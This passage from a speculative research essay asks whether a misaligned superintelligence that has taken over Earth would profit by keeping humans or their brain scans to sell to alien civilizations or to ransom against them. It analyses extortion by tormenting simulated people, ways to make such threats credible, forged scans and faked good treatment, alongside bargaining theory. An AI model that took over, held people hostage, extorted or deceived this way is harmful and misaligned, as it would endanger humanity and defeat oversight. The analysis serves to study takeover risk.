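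The AI could send scans by radio, and machines at the border could use them to build living people from local material. Nearly any living human that a buyer met there would be a reconstruction, whatever the AI had done with the people on Earth. A buyer who insisted on the originals would have to order them from Earth. They would arrive 1.5 billion years after the deal, because the order would take half a billion years to reach Earth and the journey back, at half the speed of light, would take a billion.

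The AI would also need scans on every side of its territory. With a dozen or so neighbours, it would have at least a dozen copies of everyone before it sold any.

### Proving that a human is real

Buyers would have to rely on the AI for most of what they knew about humans. One independent source is old light from Earth. In the half-light-speed example, the neighbour could watch Earth from its frontier for the last 330 million years before contact, and in that time it would see the first half billion years of Earth's history after the AI set out. With very large telescopes, it might see whether the AI had taken the planet apart. An intact planet would suggest that the AI had spared something, but the light wouldn't show how anyone there was living.

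The AI could also send a fingerprint of each scan in advance. A fingerprint is a short string of digits calculated from the scan file, and changing the file would change the digits. If the neighbour had received the fingerprint 330 million years earlier, it could be sure that the scan was at least that old, but it still couldn't tell whether the scan came from a human brain.

Comparing scans would help a buyer detect forgeries, since inventing eight billion people who remember the same events is harder than inventing one. But the AI could simulate a whole society and scan its members, whose memories would be consistent because they had really lived through the same simulated events. A buyer who wanted to rescue minds would still get minds worth rescuing, but one who wanted the history of Earth would get a forgery.

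Cruder fakes might fool a buyer that had never met a human. One commenter under Greenblatt's notes suggested that a crude imitation could even satisfy an AI's own wish for living humans, as a plush toy can satisfy a wish for a pet. But real scans take up so little room that an AI would mainly have reason to use fakes if it had failed to make any scans.

Other AIs' forgeries would lower the price that even an honest AI could get. If a buyer thought that half the humans on offer were fake and couldn't tell which, it would pay at most half as much for any of them as for a human it knew was real.

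### What copying does to a ransom

An ordinary ransom works because the kidnapper no longer has the hostage afterwards, but an AI that hands over scans can keep copies. Suppose it has computers at the border that can run a billion minds, and it threatens to run a billion people in torment. If the counterparty meets its demand and receives all billion scans, the AI still has its copies and the computers, so it could repeat the threat the next day.

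Ransoming one copy therefore doesn't protect the others. The counterparty would need the AI to delete every copy, and nobody could search a million galaxies for files that weigh about two micrograms each. In return for the ransom, it would get only a promise that the AI won't carry out the threat. A hostile civilization that wanted humans gone would have the same problem, because it could never confirm that the AI had destroyed the last one.

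Making extra copies doesn't strengthen the threat much either, because the number of computers limits how many minds can suffer at once. Some counterparties might also count two identical minds having identical experiences as one, though the AI could avoid this by giving each copy slightly different experiences.

Copying does much less damage to a sale. A buyer that restores people to good lives has what it paid for, and unused copies in the AI's storage don't make those lives worse. The buyer might worry about what the AI will do with the copies, but it would have that worry even if it didn't buy. The first copy is therefore worth nearly the full price. Further copies may be worth little to other kind civilizations once they learn that the people are already safe.

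They would learn this very slowly. In the half-light-speed example, neighbours on opposite sides of the AI's territory are a billion light-years apart. The AI could tell each of them that it was buying the last surviving humans, and neither would hear of the other's purchase for at least a billion years.

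## Would threats against humans work on another civilization?

A threat to hurt humans could work on a civilization that cared about those particular humans, believed the threat and had no firm policy against paying. Some of the AI's neighbours might be like this, but they are also the most likely to buy humans outright, and a sale would usually bring the AI about as much with less risk.

### The extortion game

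In the earlier example, the AI threatens to run a billion scans in torment unless a neighbour hands over 10 units of resources, and the neighbour would count the torment as a loss of 100 units. Suppose the torment would also use 1 unit of the AI's computing. The AI first decides whether to make the demand. If it does, the neighbour either hands over the resources or refuses. If the neighbour refuses, the AI either carries out the threat or drops it.

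| What happens | AI | Neighbour |
|---|---|---|
| The AI makes no demand | 0 | 0 |
| The neighbour pays | +10 | −10 |
| The neighbour refuses and the AI drops the threat | 0 | 0 |
| The neighbour refuses and the AI carries out the threat | −1 | −100 |

Solving a game like this starts with the last move. Once the neighbour has refused, the AI would lose 1 unit and gain nothing by tormenting humans, so it drops the threat. The neighbour can work this out in advance, so it refuses. The AI can foresee the refusal and therefore has no reason to make the demand.

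The AI can't escape the problem by choosing a threat it would enjoy carrying out, because it would then be selling its restraint rather than extorting. According to the forum post *Extortion and trade negotiations*, a situation is extortion only if carrying out the threat leaves the extorter worse off than dropping it.

The AI needs a way to commit itself. Suppose it builds a machine that nobody can switch off and that will start the torment unless payment arrives. The neighbour must then choose between losing 10 and losing 100, so it pays. It doesn't have to be sure that the machine works, because paying is the better choice whenever the chance of torment is above 10 percent.

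*The Theory and Practice of Blackmail* (Ellsberg, 1968) lists four ways to make a threat plausible. Threateners can bind themselves irrevocably, put up something they will forfeit if they back down, leave the victim unsure what would be rational, or appear irrational. An AI should be able to bind itself easily, by rewriting its own code or building a second AI with fixed instructions. Convincing the neighbour that it has done so is harder. The AI could transmit the controlling program, but the neighbour couldn't tell whether that program was really running. It would be more convincing to torment a few people immediately and let the neighbour examine the results.

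The economist Reinhard Selten met the same difficulty in his 1977 model of kidnapping. His rational kidnapper never kills the hostage, because killing brings in no ransom and makes the punishment worse. To explain why families pay, Selten assumed that a kidnapper might kill in anger, and that this becomes more likely the further the family's offer falls short of the demand. Let a be the chance of a killing if the family offers nothing, and w the value it puts on the hostage's life. Leaving aside the chance that the police catch the kidnapper, the largest demand the family will meet in full is

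aw/(1 + a)

If w is 100, a demand for 10 units works when a is at least 1/9. An AI may be unable to lose its temper, but it could get the same effect by leaving the decision to a random device that it can't override.

### Baumann's three conditions

Tobias Baumann, who studies how future conflicts could cause suffering on a huge scale, worked out when extortion is attractive in *Heuristics to assess the feasibility of threats*, and developed the idea in *Factors of extortion scenarios*. He thinks it works well only under three conditions:

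1. The threatener can gain much more than it can lose.
2. The victim can gain little by holding out, compared with what it can lose.
3. The threat hurts the victim much more than it hurts the threatener.

In Baumann's example, Alice and Bob have $10,000 each. Alice has a button that destroys all of Bob's money and $500 of her own, and she demands $1,000 not to press it. Baumann then gives Bob a button that destroys $2,000 of Alice's money and $1,000 of his own. If Bob is certain to press his button after Alice presses hers, she would lose $2,500 by pressing it.

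| Ratio | Alice and Bob | With Bob's button | The AI and its neighbour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threatener's possible gain to its possible loss | 2 | 0.4 | 10 |
| Victim's possible gain from holding out to its possible loss | 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.11 |
| Harm to the victim to harm to the threatener | 20 | 4.4 | 100 |

On these numbers, the AI is in a much better position than Alice. Computing takes few resources, and a huge civilization with saturating values might give up as much as 100 million stars to protect humans. But the numbers don't include retaliation and lost trade, which could harm the AI most.

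They also understate what paying would cost the neighbour, because the AI keeps copies of the scans and can repeat the demand. If each payment had a 90 percent chance of bringing another demand of the same size, the neighbour could expect to pay 100 units in total, as much as it would lose by refusing. Baumann adds that giving in also encourages other extorters, so paying $10,000 can end up costing far more than that.

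If a civilization were curious about humans but didn't mind their torment, the AI could threaten to delete the scans instead. But the civilization would lose only something it found interesting, and the AI could no longer sell the deleted scans to anyone else.

### Refusing to pay

If the AI knows that a neighbour will refuse whatever happens, committing to the threat can only lose it 1 unit. Soares used this argument in 2022 against people who hoped to threaten a misaligned AI into sparing humanity. He argued that sophisticated agents ignore threats, because giving in attracts more of them, and that anyone who makes a threat because it might work has "already lost". The only threat worth taking seriously would come from someone who would carry it out even knowing that it would achieve nothing. The same argument would protect an alien civilization from the AI.

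A threatener might really be that stubborn. Soares replied that if sophisticated agents gave in to stubborn threateners, others would make themselves stubborn on purpose and hide the evidence that they had done so. He called this a "pretty-strong guess", and it depends on what kinds of agents are common in the universe.

A neighbour doesn't have to refuse every threat, as long as it gives in too rarely for the AI to gain from making them. In the example, the AI gains 10 units if the neighbour gives in and loses 1 if the neighbour refuses, so the neighbour could give in up to one time in 11 before the AI gained on average. If the AI lost only a hundredth of a unit by carrying out the torment, that limit would fall to about one time in 1,000. The neighbour therefore has to refuse more consistently when a threat is easier to carry out.

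A civilization's policy of refusing to pay protects it only if the AI can tell that the civilization has that policy. Suppose one neighbour in five would pay and the AI can't tell which. If the AI commits to threatening all of them, it makes an average profit of 1.2 units per neighbour, even though it has to carry out the threat four times out of five. Announcing the policy doesn't help the AI tell them apart, because a civilization that secretly meant to pay would make the same announcement.

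Some alien civilizations would probably give in to threats against humans. Baumann notes that an agent that considers only what its own choices cause would give in to a sufficiently credible threat. He also imagines two agents who can read each other's source code perfectly. The victim might refuse, leaving the threatener with no reason to try, but it's just as plausible that the threatener commits first and the victim gives in. He sees no obvious solution, and doesn't know whether better prediction helps the threatener or the victim.

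If only a small group within a civilization cares about humans, the AI can threaten that group alone. Everyone else then has little reason to retaliate, though they might still punish the AI if they objected to extortion in general. Threatening several such groups at once is less likely to work, because each may wait for another to give in.

Human governments already have something like a refusal policy in the rule that they should never negotiate with hostage-takers. In 1988, the economists Harvey Lapan and Todd Sandler found that this rule relies on several unstated assumptions. Would-be hostage-takers must fully believe the pledge and want nothing except concessions, everyone must know the payoffs, and the government's defences must be strong enough to deter every attacker. Otherwise, someone will eventually take a hostage so valuable that the government breaks its word.

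Some of these assumptions hold better for civilizations than for governments. Terrorists often want publicity, which they get even if nobody pays, while the AI wants only resources. A civilization that can rewrite its own decision-making may also keep a pledge more reliably than an elected government.

But the human rule against giving in to hostage-takers is mainly meant to deter hostage-taking, and it is too late for that here. The AI will have scanned humans long before any pledge to refuse reaches it, and it has a reason to keep the scans in case it can sell them. A refusal policy can only make the scans useless for extortion. There is also no police force between civilizations, so any punishment would have to come from the victims or their allies.

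### Commitments made in ignorance

Soares's argument works best when each side knows the other's policy before choosing its own. In *The Commitment Races problem*, AI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo describes what can happen when they don't. In a game of Chicken, two drivers race toward each other and the one who swerves loses. If one of them visibly throws out the steering wheel, the other has to swerve. Both therefore want to commit first, before they have learned much or thought hard, and they crash if they both throw out their wheels at once.

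Kokotajlo imagines two AIs that each resolve early on to punish anyone who bullies them. They have slightly different ideas of what counts as bullying, and when they meet many years later, they are locked into all-out war. He describes his claims as weakly held, but the example fits civilizations at a border very well. If two civilizations start a billion light-years apart and both spread at half the speed of light, neither frontier sees any sign of the other civilization for 670 million years, so they make any earlier commitments without knowing anything about each other.

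Even reasonable definitions of bullying can conflict. Kokotajlo mentions two standard rules for a fair split. The Nash bargaining solution maximizes the product of the two sides' gains, and the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each side the same fraction of the most it could get. Suppose the AI and its neighbour are dividing some empty galaxies. The AI's satisfaction grows in proportion to its share, while the neighbour's grows only as the square root of its share. The Nash rule gives the AI 67 percent and the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule gives it 62 percent. If the AI has sworn to fight for its Nash share and the neighbour has sworn to resist any demand above the AI's Kalai–Smorodinsky share, they will go to war over 5 percent of the territory.

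The same can happen with threats, because people disagree about what counts as a threat. Baumann points out that a law punishing people who fail to rescue a stranger is technically extortion of anyone who wouldn't otherwise have helped. The AI might sincerely regard "pay, or I delete the scans" as a sale, while its neighbour might have committed itself half a billion years earlier to punishing such demands.

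*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, a 2025 forum post, argues that advanced AIs needn't rush to commit. Each side can refuse to look at the other until it has thought carefully and settled on a fair demand. It can also commit to punishing excessive demands in proportion, so that a small disagreement does only a little damage. Under the post's rule, if both sides demand 51 percent, each ends up with 47 percent. Larger excesses do much more damage. If both demand 60 percent, each ends up with 20 percent and the remaining 60 percent is destroyed.

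The author later found a possibly fatal flaw. If everyone makes an exception for opponents that committed themselves without knowing about the exception, committing early and blindly becomes a winning strategy again. The exception seems harmless because giving in to such an opponent can't have encouraged it to commit.

The Center on Long-Term Risk, which works on preventing conflict between powerful AIs, uses a similar 60 percent example in *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (2026). Two AIs each lock a successor into demanding 60 percent of something before either learns what the other has done. A commenter expected sophisticated agents to solve this easily, because it isn't rational to threaten someone known to refuse. The agenda's author replied that the other side may have committed itself earlier, when it still expected a different policy.

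### Bargaining that survives disagreement

The agenda's proposed remedy is a safe Pareto improvement, a change in how the parties bargain that leaves all of them better off whatever strategies they started with. Oesterheld and Conitzer introduced the term in 2022. Its appeal is that the parties don't have to agree on what would be fair or who would have won.

In *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026) give an example based on Chicken. If both players dare, each loses 9. If both swerve, each gets 3. If only one dares, that player gets 5 and the other gets 1. One player can also concede, which gives that player nothing and the opponent 8. No sensible player would concede, but the total payoff of 8 is higher than in any other outcome.

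Before playing, both sides agree to write down "dare" or "swerve" and to let the two notes decide what they do. If only one writes "dare", they use the concession and split the 8 points, with 5 going to the side that wrote "dare" and 3 to the other. If both write "swerve", they split the points equally. If both write "dare", they crash with probability 5/12 and otherwise swerve, so each loses 2 points on average.

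| Choices | Original game | With the agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Both dare | −9 each | −2 each |
| One dares | 5 and 1 | 5 and 3 |
| Both swerve | 3 each | 4 each |

Every payoff on the right is half the original payoff plus 2.5, so the strategic problem is the same as before and the players should write down whatever they would have done anyway. No outcome is worse for either of them, and most are better.

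An AI and a neighbouring civilization could use the same method to handle a border dispute or a threat against humans. One version, called a surrogate goal, redirects threats toward something harmless, so nobody suffers if bargaining fails.

These agreements need commitments that each side can trust. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2025) studies promises that the other party can check afterwards by watching what happens, including promises to give up certain actions. A promise not to move a fleet of probes might qualify, but a promise not to torment people inside a computer wouldn't, because the neighbour can't see inside it.

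Each side also has to want the same agreement. DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2024), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, consider players that hand their decisions to programs which can read each other's code. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's agenda, they find conditions under which all the players would choose an agreement that leaves each at least as well off as if it had fully conceded. The agenda lists two remaining concerns: players who expect a less harmful outcome may demand more, and an early commitment may rule out such agreements. Civilizations that can't communicate for hundreds of millions of years have plenty of time to make such a commitment before they can negotiate.

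### Retaliation and relative strength

A neighbour could also threaten to hit back. Suppose it commits to answering any torment by destroying 19 units' worth of the AI's territory. The AI would then lose 20 units whenever it had to carry out its threat, and extortion would be worthwhile only if more than two-thirds of its victims gave in, rather than more than one in 11. Retaliation also hurts the retaliator, so it too requires commitment. Baumann thinks people find it easier to commit to retaliation than to extortion.

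Whether retaliation is possible depends on how strong the two sides are. Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* applies a standard model of war to a conflict between humans and AIs of roughly human ability. Since war destroys resources, some peaceful division should be better for both sides than fighting. Suppose the AI and an alien neighbour both claim 100 galaxies, and each would lose the equivalent of 10 in a war. If they agree that their chances are even, each expects 40 from fighting and should accept any division that gives it more than that. But if the AI thinks it has a 70 percent chance of winning and the neighbour thinks its own chance is 60 percent, the AI will want at least 60 galaxies and the neighbour at least 50, which is more than the 100 they have to divide.

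Goldstein expects such disagreements between humans and AIs because AI abilities are hard to measure. Two civilizations that have just met would know even less about each other. He also thinks wars are harder to limit when the two sides have little in common. Human armies can agree to spare each other's prisoners because both have soldiers to lose. An AI may have nobody it wants back, in which case a neighbour that cares about humans couldn't protect them by offering to treat prisoners from the AI's side well in return.

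Goldstein excludes very unequal opponents, since people who step on anthills don't bargain with the ants. An AI far stronger than its neighbour wouldn't need hostages, because it could take what it wanted. A far weaker AI might lose its scans along with its territory. Humans are therefore most useful as hostages when neither side could easily defeat the other. Two civilizations whose technology has reached the limits of physics may well be in that position, though one could still have many more galaxies near the border.

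A weak AI might do better to use humans as a shield, threatening to torment them if the neighbour attacked but demanding no payment. This is more believable than ordinary extortion because an AI that is about to lose everything has little left to lose by carrying out the threat. A policy of refusing demands for payment also might not cover it. But the threat works only on an attacker that cares more about humans than about the territory it could gain or whatever danger the AI poses.

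### What later neighbours would learn

The AI may have a dozen direct neighbours and, if Hanson is right, may eventually encounter thousands of other civilizations. Carrying out a threat against one might frighten the rest. If the AI could get 10 units from each of its 11 other neighbours, using 1 unit to torment humans would be worthwhile even if it made each neighbour just 1 percentage point more likely to give in, because the expected gain would be 1.1 units. A large audience can therefore make a threat credible without any special commitment.

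In 1978, Selten published a puzzle about this kind of reasoning, called the chain store paradox. When the AI meets its last neighbour, it has nobody left to frighten, so it drops the threat and the neighbour refuses. The second-to-last neighbour can foresee this, so frightening it would achieve nothing either, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier neighbour, back to the first. But the argument requires everyone to know which neighbour is the last, and an AI in an expanding universe probably wouldn't know.

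A reputation for cruelty also has drawbacks. The forum post *Extortion beats brinksmanship, but the audience matters* points out that the United States and the Soviet Union didn't have to worry during the Cold War about how their threats would look to other comparable powers, because there were none. Other civilizations would be watching the AI, and they might respond by refusing to trade, arming themselves or forming alliances against it. Baumann thinks a reputation for extortion usually does the extorter more harm than good, though he is far from certain.

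A warning about the AI could reach a civilization after the AI does. Suppose the AI meets one neighbour after a billion years and another, on the opposite side of its territory, after 2 billion. If its frontiers move at half light speed, the two meeting places are 1.5 billion light-years apart. Even if the first neighbour broadcast a warning as soon as it met the AI, the second would receive it half a billion years after its own first meeting. Until then, the AI could claim any history it liked. But an AI that planned to trade for 100 billion years would still have to deal with its reputation after the warning arrived.

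A fearsome reputation would take just as long to spread, and the AI would struggle to prove that it deserved one. Outsiders can't see what happens inside its computers, so if a civilization refused its demands, the AI could claim to be tormenting people without doing so. Neighbours that realized this would fear its threats less.

### Selling, trading and behaving well

The AI has other ways to use humans or to get resources, and extortion compares badly with most of them.

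| What the AI does | What the neighbour has to believe | What happens if the neighbour refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Sells the scans | They are records of real people | The AI keeps them for another buyer |
| Threatens to torment people | The AI will do it if refused and won't if paid | The AI backs down, or carries it out and risks retaliation |
| Trades territory | The AI will respect the agreement | The border stays in dispute or where it was |
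| Shows that it treats humans well | The treatment is real, and a ruthless AI wouldn't have bothered | The AI has used some resources for nothing |

A seller doesn't have to commit to doing anything harmful, and the buyer can examine what it has bought. The two sides can also exchange scans and payment in small batches, so neither can cheat the other out of much. A victim of extortion has no such protection, because the AI can keep copies of the scans.

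The AI also couldn't charge much more for sparing humans than for restoring them. Humans make better hostages than newly made minds mainly when the neighbour cares about these particular people, and such a neighbour would probably pay to have them restored. In the running example, the neighbour values their restoration at 100 units and their torment at minus 100, so it would pay at most 100 units either to restore them or to prevent their torment.

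The exception is a neighbour that cares much more about preventing agony than about providing good lives. If it counted the torment as a loss of 1,000 units, the AI could demand up to ten times as much through a threat as through a sale. Extortion is most promising against such a neighbour, but that neighbour also has the strongest reason to prepare a refusal policy and the means to retaliate.

Ordinary trade could be worth far more to the AI than humans. If peaceful dealings with one neighbour, such as settling the border or exchanging knowledge, made a territory of 100 trillion stars 1 percent more useful to the AI, the gain would equal a trillion stars. The most generous buyer in the earlier examples would give 100 million stars for humans, a ten-thousandth as much. A threat against humans therefore wouldn't be worth making if it had more than a one in 10,000 chance of ruining the relationship.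 The 1 percent is only an illustration, but what the AI received for humans would have to be very large, or its other trade very small, for the threat to be worthwhile.

Treating humans well might help the AI in its other dealings, according to the reputation argument in *Why ASI Might Preserve Its Progenitors*. The AI might treat them well to avoid punishment by alien AIs that are loyal to their makers, and also to join what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls the cosmic host, the powerful beings whose shared norms might govern the universe on the largest scale.

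Sparing humans takes so few resources that even a ruthless AI would do it if it expected neighbours to check. Their survival would therefore show little except that the AI had planned ahead. The essay suggests that greater generosity would be better evidence. The AI would have to be much more generous, since even 1,000 stars for humans would be only a hundred-billionth of a territory of 100 trillion stars.

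Yudkowsky and Soares have suggested that AIs could establish trust more directly by inspecting each other's minds, redesigning themselves so that others can see they are trustworthy, or jointly building a third AI to represent them both. Neighbours that could do this would have little use for humans as evidence. *Why ASI Might Preserve Its Progenitors* replies that an AI which opens its mind to a stranger also reveals its abilities and weaknesses, and that the stranger may be clever enough to fake what it shows in return. Well-treated humans would provide evidence of trustworthiness without either side having to expose itself.

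That reply is reasonable, but the AI could fake the humans' happiness. The author had no strong answer and suggested only that an honest AI would welcome observers and keep durable records. Observers from a neighbour half a billion light-years away couldn't reach Earth until long after the two civilizations had to decide whether to trust each other. The neighbour could question uploads at the border instead, but the AI would choose which uploads to send and could edit their memories beforehand.

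An AI that wanted to use humans as evidence of how it treats the weak would also have to give up threatening them. If it tormented people to extort one neighbouring civilization, it couldn't expect another to admire its restraint once the two had shared information. Selling copies of humans is easier to combine with good treatment, since the AI can offer copies to anyone who wants them while letting the originals live well, and show neighbours how the originals are treated.

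## Does keeping humans pay in expectation?

Under favourable guesses about aliens, a misaligned AI would gain a few billionths of its total resources by keeping humans, and under unfavourable guesses it would gain less than a millionth of that amount. Keeping humans would use an amount of resources somewhere between the two, so whether the AI should expect a net gain depends on numbers that nobody can check. Keeping scans of humans would produce a net gain under a wider range of guesses than keeping living people.

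### The test

Keeping humans pays if

P(encounter) × P(counterparty cares) × P(bargain succeeds) × payment × discount factor > cost

This condition adds a discount factor to the earlier one and measures payment and cost as fractions of the AI's total resources. It also counts the chance that the AI kept the right form of humans as part of the bargain. The discount factor is how much the AI values resources received at the meeting relative to having them now, and it equals 1 for a perfectly patient AI.

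The AI's return on keeping humans is only what it gains beyond the alternative that uses the fewest resources. If a neighbouring civilization would give up just as much to protect newly made minds, keeping humans adds nothing. If a buyer would give 100 stars for people restored from scans and 101 for people who had stayed alive, keeping them alive earns the AI one more star, so it is worthwhile only if the extra resources it takes are worth less than a star.

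Yudkowsky (2024) makes a similar point about prices in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*. The billionaire Bernard Arnault would pay $77 for a cookie only if it were worth more than that to him and he couldn't buy one for less elsewhere. By that standard, the AI could charge much more for particular people than for happy minds in general.

### What keeping humans costs

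An AI that keeps people alive loses resources mostly through delay, because it has to build shelters and move everyone into them before its industry makes the Earth uninhabitable. *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* estimates that this would probably slow the industrial expansion by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year. Greenblatt imagines the AI running its industry at full speed until it can build the shelters, pausing only if people would otherwise die in the meantime, and then finishing the expansion. He estimates that the AI would lose well under one billionth of the resources it could eventually reach. Leaving the Earth intact would delay the expansion longer, probably by less than a year and at most by about three.

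Cosmology supports his figure. Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, calculates that the region we could ever reach loses about one part in 5 billion of its volume each year, as the expansion of the universe carries galaxies away. That comes to about three galaxies a year. Ord counts 20 billion galaxies in the region, more than the 4 billion used so far, but the fraction lost is the same either way.

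*A causal limit to communication within an expanding cosmological civilization* (2022) treats the distance to the cosmic event horizon, the farthest that anything leaving Earth can travel, as a budget that waiting uses up just as travelling does. An AI that launches its probes a year late therefore can't reach as far in any direction, whereas an AI that gives humans a star loses only that star.

| What the AI does | Cost as a fraction of its resources |
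|---|---|
| Launches a month late | 2 × 10⁻¹¹ |
| Launches a year late | 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Launches three years late | 6 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Scans everyone (Greenblatt's guess) | 10⁻¹² |
| Gives humans one star permanently | 10⁻²¹ to 10⁻²³ |

The losses from launching late are based on Ord's rate, and the loss from giving up one star is based on his estimate that the reachable region holds between 10²¹ and 10²³ stars. Even if the region held ten thousand times fewer stars, giving up one would lose far less than a month's delay.

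The figure for scans is the least reliable. A trillionth corresponds to a delay of about two days, which seems very short for scanning eight billion people. Greenblatt himself wrote in the comments that scanning people and sheltering them would probably cause comparable delays. If so, scanning people would save the AI little time over sheltering them. The AI could still keep the delay short by freezing brains quickly and scanning them later.

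Materials are a much smaller problem. One forum commenter estimated that a space station with an apartment for everyone would take about 1,000 cubic kilometres of material, or a billionth of the Earth's volume.

Yudkowsky calculates that an AI that enclosed the sun in energy collectors would lose 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the sun's energy by leaving a hole for sunlight to reach the Earth. This is a fraction of one star's output, whereas the similar figure for a few years' delay is a fraction of everything the AI will ever own. If the AI needed the sun's full power for ten years before it could launch its probes, leaving the hole would delay the launch by about a seventh of a second.

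A delay in launching also loses the AI nothing if it would have waited anyway. Ord points out that waiting a year is worthwhile if it makes spacecraft even one part in 5 billion faster. An AI that reasoned this way might spend years improving its probes, and it could shelter or scan people in the meantime without launching any later.

Delay loses an AI a larger share of its territory if it has neighbours. *Long-term implications of observing an expanding cosmological civilization* (Olson 2016) finds that almost any expanding civilization we could plausibly detect would limit our own expansion to some extent. Suppose the AI has neighbours a billion light-years away on every side, and all the frontiers move at half the speed of light. If the AI starts a year late, its borders end up a quarter of a light-year closer to Earth, and it loses about 1.5 billionths of its territory. That is seven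 or eight times the fraction it would lose in an empty universe, because its territory is much smaller.

### Two sets of guesses

The table compares two sets of inputs for a perfectly patient AI.

| | Favourable | Unfavourable | Favourable divided by unfavourable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of an encounter | 0.5 | 0.1 | 5 |
| Chance that the counterparty cares | 0.05 | 0.001 | 50 |
| Chance that the bargain succeeds | 0.1 | 0.01 | 10 |
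| Payment | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁹ | 1,000 |
| Expected gain | 2.5 × 10⁻⁹ | 10⁻¹⁵ | 2.5 million |

Under favourable assumptions, the expected gain from keeping humans exceeds both the one-billionth loss from keeping living people and the one-trillionth loss from keeping scans. If alien civilizations are close, it would also outweigh the loss from a delay of up to 20 months. Under unfavourable assumptions, the gain is a thousandth of the loss from keeping scans.

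All the inputs are guesses, but some are better supported than others. The encounter figures fall within the range allowed by competing rules for reasoning from our own existence. The 0.05 is Yudkowsky's offhand estimate of the chance that unknown aliens are nice, and the 0.001 multiplies that by an assumed one-in-50 chance that a species also aligns its AI. The chances of a successful bargain are not based on any model.

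The size of the payment makes the most difference. The most generous buyer in the earlier examples would give a millionth of its territory to an AI with a territory of the same size. If that buyer divided the same sum among 1,000 species, humanity's share would be a billionth. A buyer with linear values might stop at 100 stars, a trillionth of a territory of 100 trillion stars. Even a guaranteed sale at that price would only just cover the cost of scans.

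The AI can weight each set of guesses by how likely it thinks that set is to be right. If it thinks they are equally likely, its expected gain is about 1.25 × 10⁻⁹, nearly all of it from the favourable set. Even if it gives the favourable set only a 1 in 2,500 chance, the expected gain is a trillionth, enough to justify keeping scans. Multiplying together a middle value for each input would hide the favourable set's contribution, just as single best guesses hide unlikely but important cases in the Drake equation.

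Keeping people alive is worthwhile only if it gains the AI more than keeping scans of them would. Suppose one caring buyer in 100 would refuse restored people and trade only for those who had stayed alive. Even on the favourable guesses, those buyers add only 2.5 × 10⁻¹¹ to the expected gain. That would barely offset the loss from a month's delay in an empty universe, and would not offset the loss from a year's.

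### Small fraction or large loss?

A billionth of the AI's resources could still be several galaxies, and people disagree about whether an AI would consider that a small sacrifice. Yudkowsky thinks it wouldn't give up even a tiny fraction without a reason. He compares an AI that collects the sun's energy leaving Earth its sunlight to Bernard Arnault giving away $77 of his $170 billion, and Arnault won't send a stranger $77 just because he is rich. Even if Arnault spent his whole fortune on random $77 purchases, he could make fewer than three billion of them, and there are far more things than that to buy.

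The commenter who made the peaches-and-apples comparison argued that an AI would give up a galaxy for the Earth only if its other goals had strongly diminishing returns. Greenblatt replied by distinguishing people who would spend a billionth of their wealth on something, however rich they turned out to be, from people who would spend only a fixed amount. He expects the first kind of caring to be fairly common. Another commenter thought it "absolutely bonkers" to expect a superintelligence to ignore scale the way humans do.

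The losses are large in absolute terms. *Forecast for the Next Eon* counts the human lifetimes lost when a civilization delays colonizing space by a century, and calls the information lost "astonishing by any standard". A commenter under Greenblatt's notes assumed that keeping a person alive in minimal comfort would take 100 times their weight in matter. He estimated that the same matter could do about 10³⁹ computing operations in one second, which would take all of today's computers about 3 billion years.

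But what the AI gets in trade can be enormous too. If keeping eight billion people took 100 times their weight in matter, it would use less than a ten-quadrillionth of the matter in an average star. If aliens gave the AI even one such star in return, it would get that matter back more than ten quadrillion times over. Trade also gives the AI a reason to keep humans, which Yudkowsky finds missing. He says that Arnault could easily spend $77 on a cookie "if he wanted to", and that whether he would depends almost entirely on that condition.

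The choice between fractions and absolute amounts matters most when the AI doesn't know whether it is alone. Under the favourable guesses, if the AI has neighbours, it owns a million galaxies and hopes to receive one more, so its expected gain is 0.0025 galaxies. But there is also a 50 percent chance that it meets no one and can spread to all 4 billion reachable galaxies. It would then lose about 0.07 galaxies to a month's delay, or 0.03 when weighted by the 50 percent chance.

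An AI with linear values cares about the number of galaxies it gets rather than the fraction, so by sheltering people it would lose more than ten times what it could expect to gain. With scans, it would lose an expected 0.002 galaxies, slightly less than it could expect to gain. If it were 99 percent sure of meeting aliens, it would lose an expected 0.0008 galaxies from a month's delay and gain an expected 0.005, so sheltering people would be worthwhile. The chance of an encounter can therefore determine whether this AI benefits from sheltering people, though it makes the least difference to an AI that cares about fractions.

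For an AI with linear values, the decision also depends heavily on whether gathering people would delay its launch. If it would have spent that time improving its probes anyway, even a small chance of finding alien buyers could be enough to justify gathering them.

### Waiting a billion years for payment

An AI that is extremely patient by human standards might still not wait for alien buyers. If it discounts the future at a yearly rate r, a payment T years away is worth e⁻ʳᵀ times as much as the same payment now.

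| Yearly discount rate | Value after 200 million years | Value after 1 billion years |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁹ | 82% | 37% |
| 10⁻⁸ | 14% | 0.005% |
| 10⁻⁷ | two billionths | 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴ |

At a rate of 10⁻⁸ per year, or one percent per million years, a wait of a billion years cuts the payment's value by a factor of about 20,000. The gain in the favourable case falls to about 10⁻¹³, which is less than it takes to keep either living people or scans. At 10⁻⁷ per year, the gain is practically zero.

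The factor of 20,000 somewhat exaggerates the damage, because an AI that discounts the future also cares less about its own distant galaxies. If its territory grows outward steadily until the meeting, the expected gain, as a fraction of the discounted value of everything it owns, falls by a factor of about 130, to 2 × 10⁻¹¹. But discounting also increases the loss from delay. At a discount rate of 10⁻⁸ a year, delaying the whole expansion by a month loses 8 × 10⁻¹⁰ of that value, and even a two-day delay for scanning loses 5 × 10⁻¹¹. Both losses exceed the expected gain, so neither option is worthwhile.

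Greenblatt allows that an AI might not bother to save people if it is so impatient that a month's delay would lose it much more than a millionth of everything, which requires a discount rate above about 10⁻⁵ a year. An AI could be a thousand times more patient than that and still not care about a payment in a billion years. Such an AI might spare humans out of slight kindness, but not in the hope of selling them. Greenblatt adds that very impatient AIs are less likely to take over, because they gain less from a takeover and are more willing to accept deals from humans. An AI that has taken over is therefore probably more patient than average.

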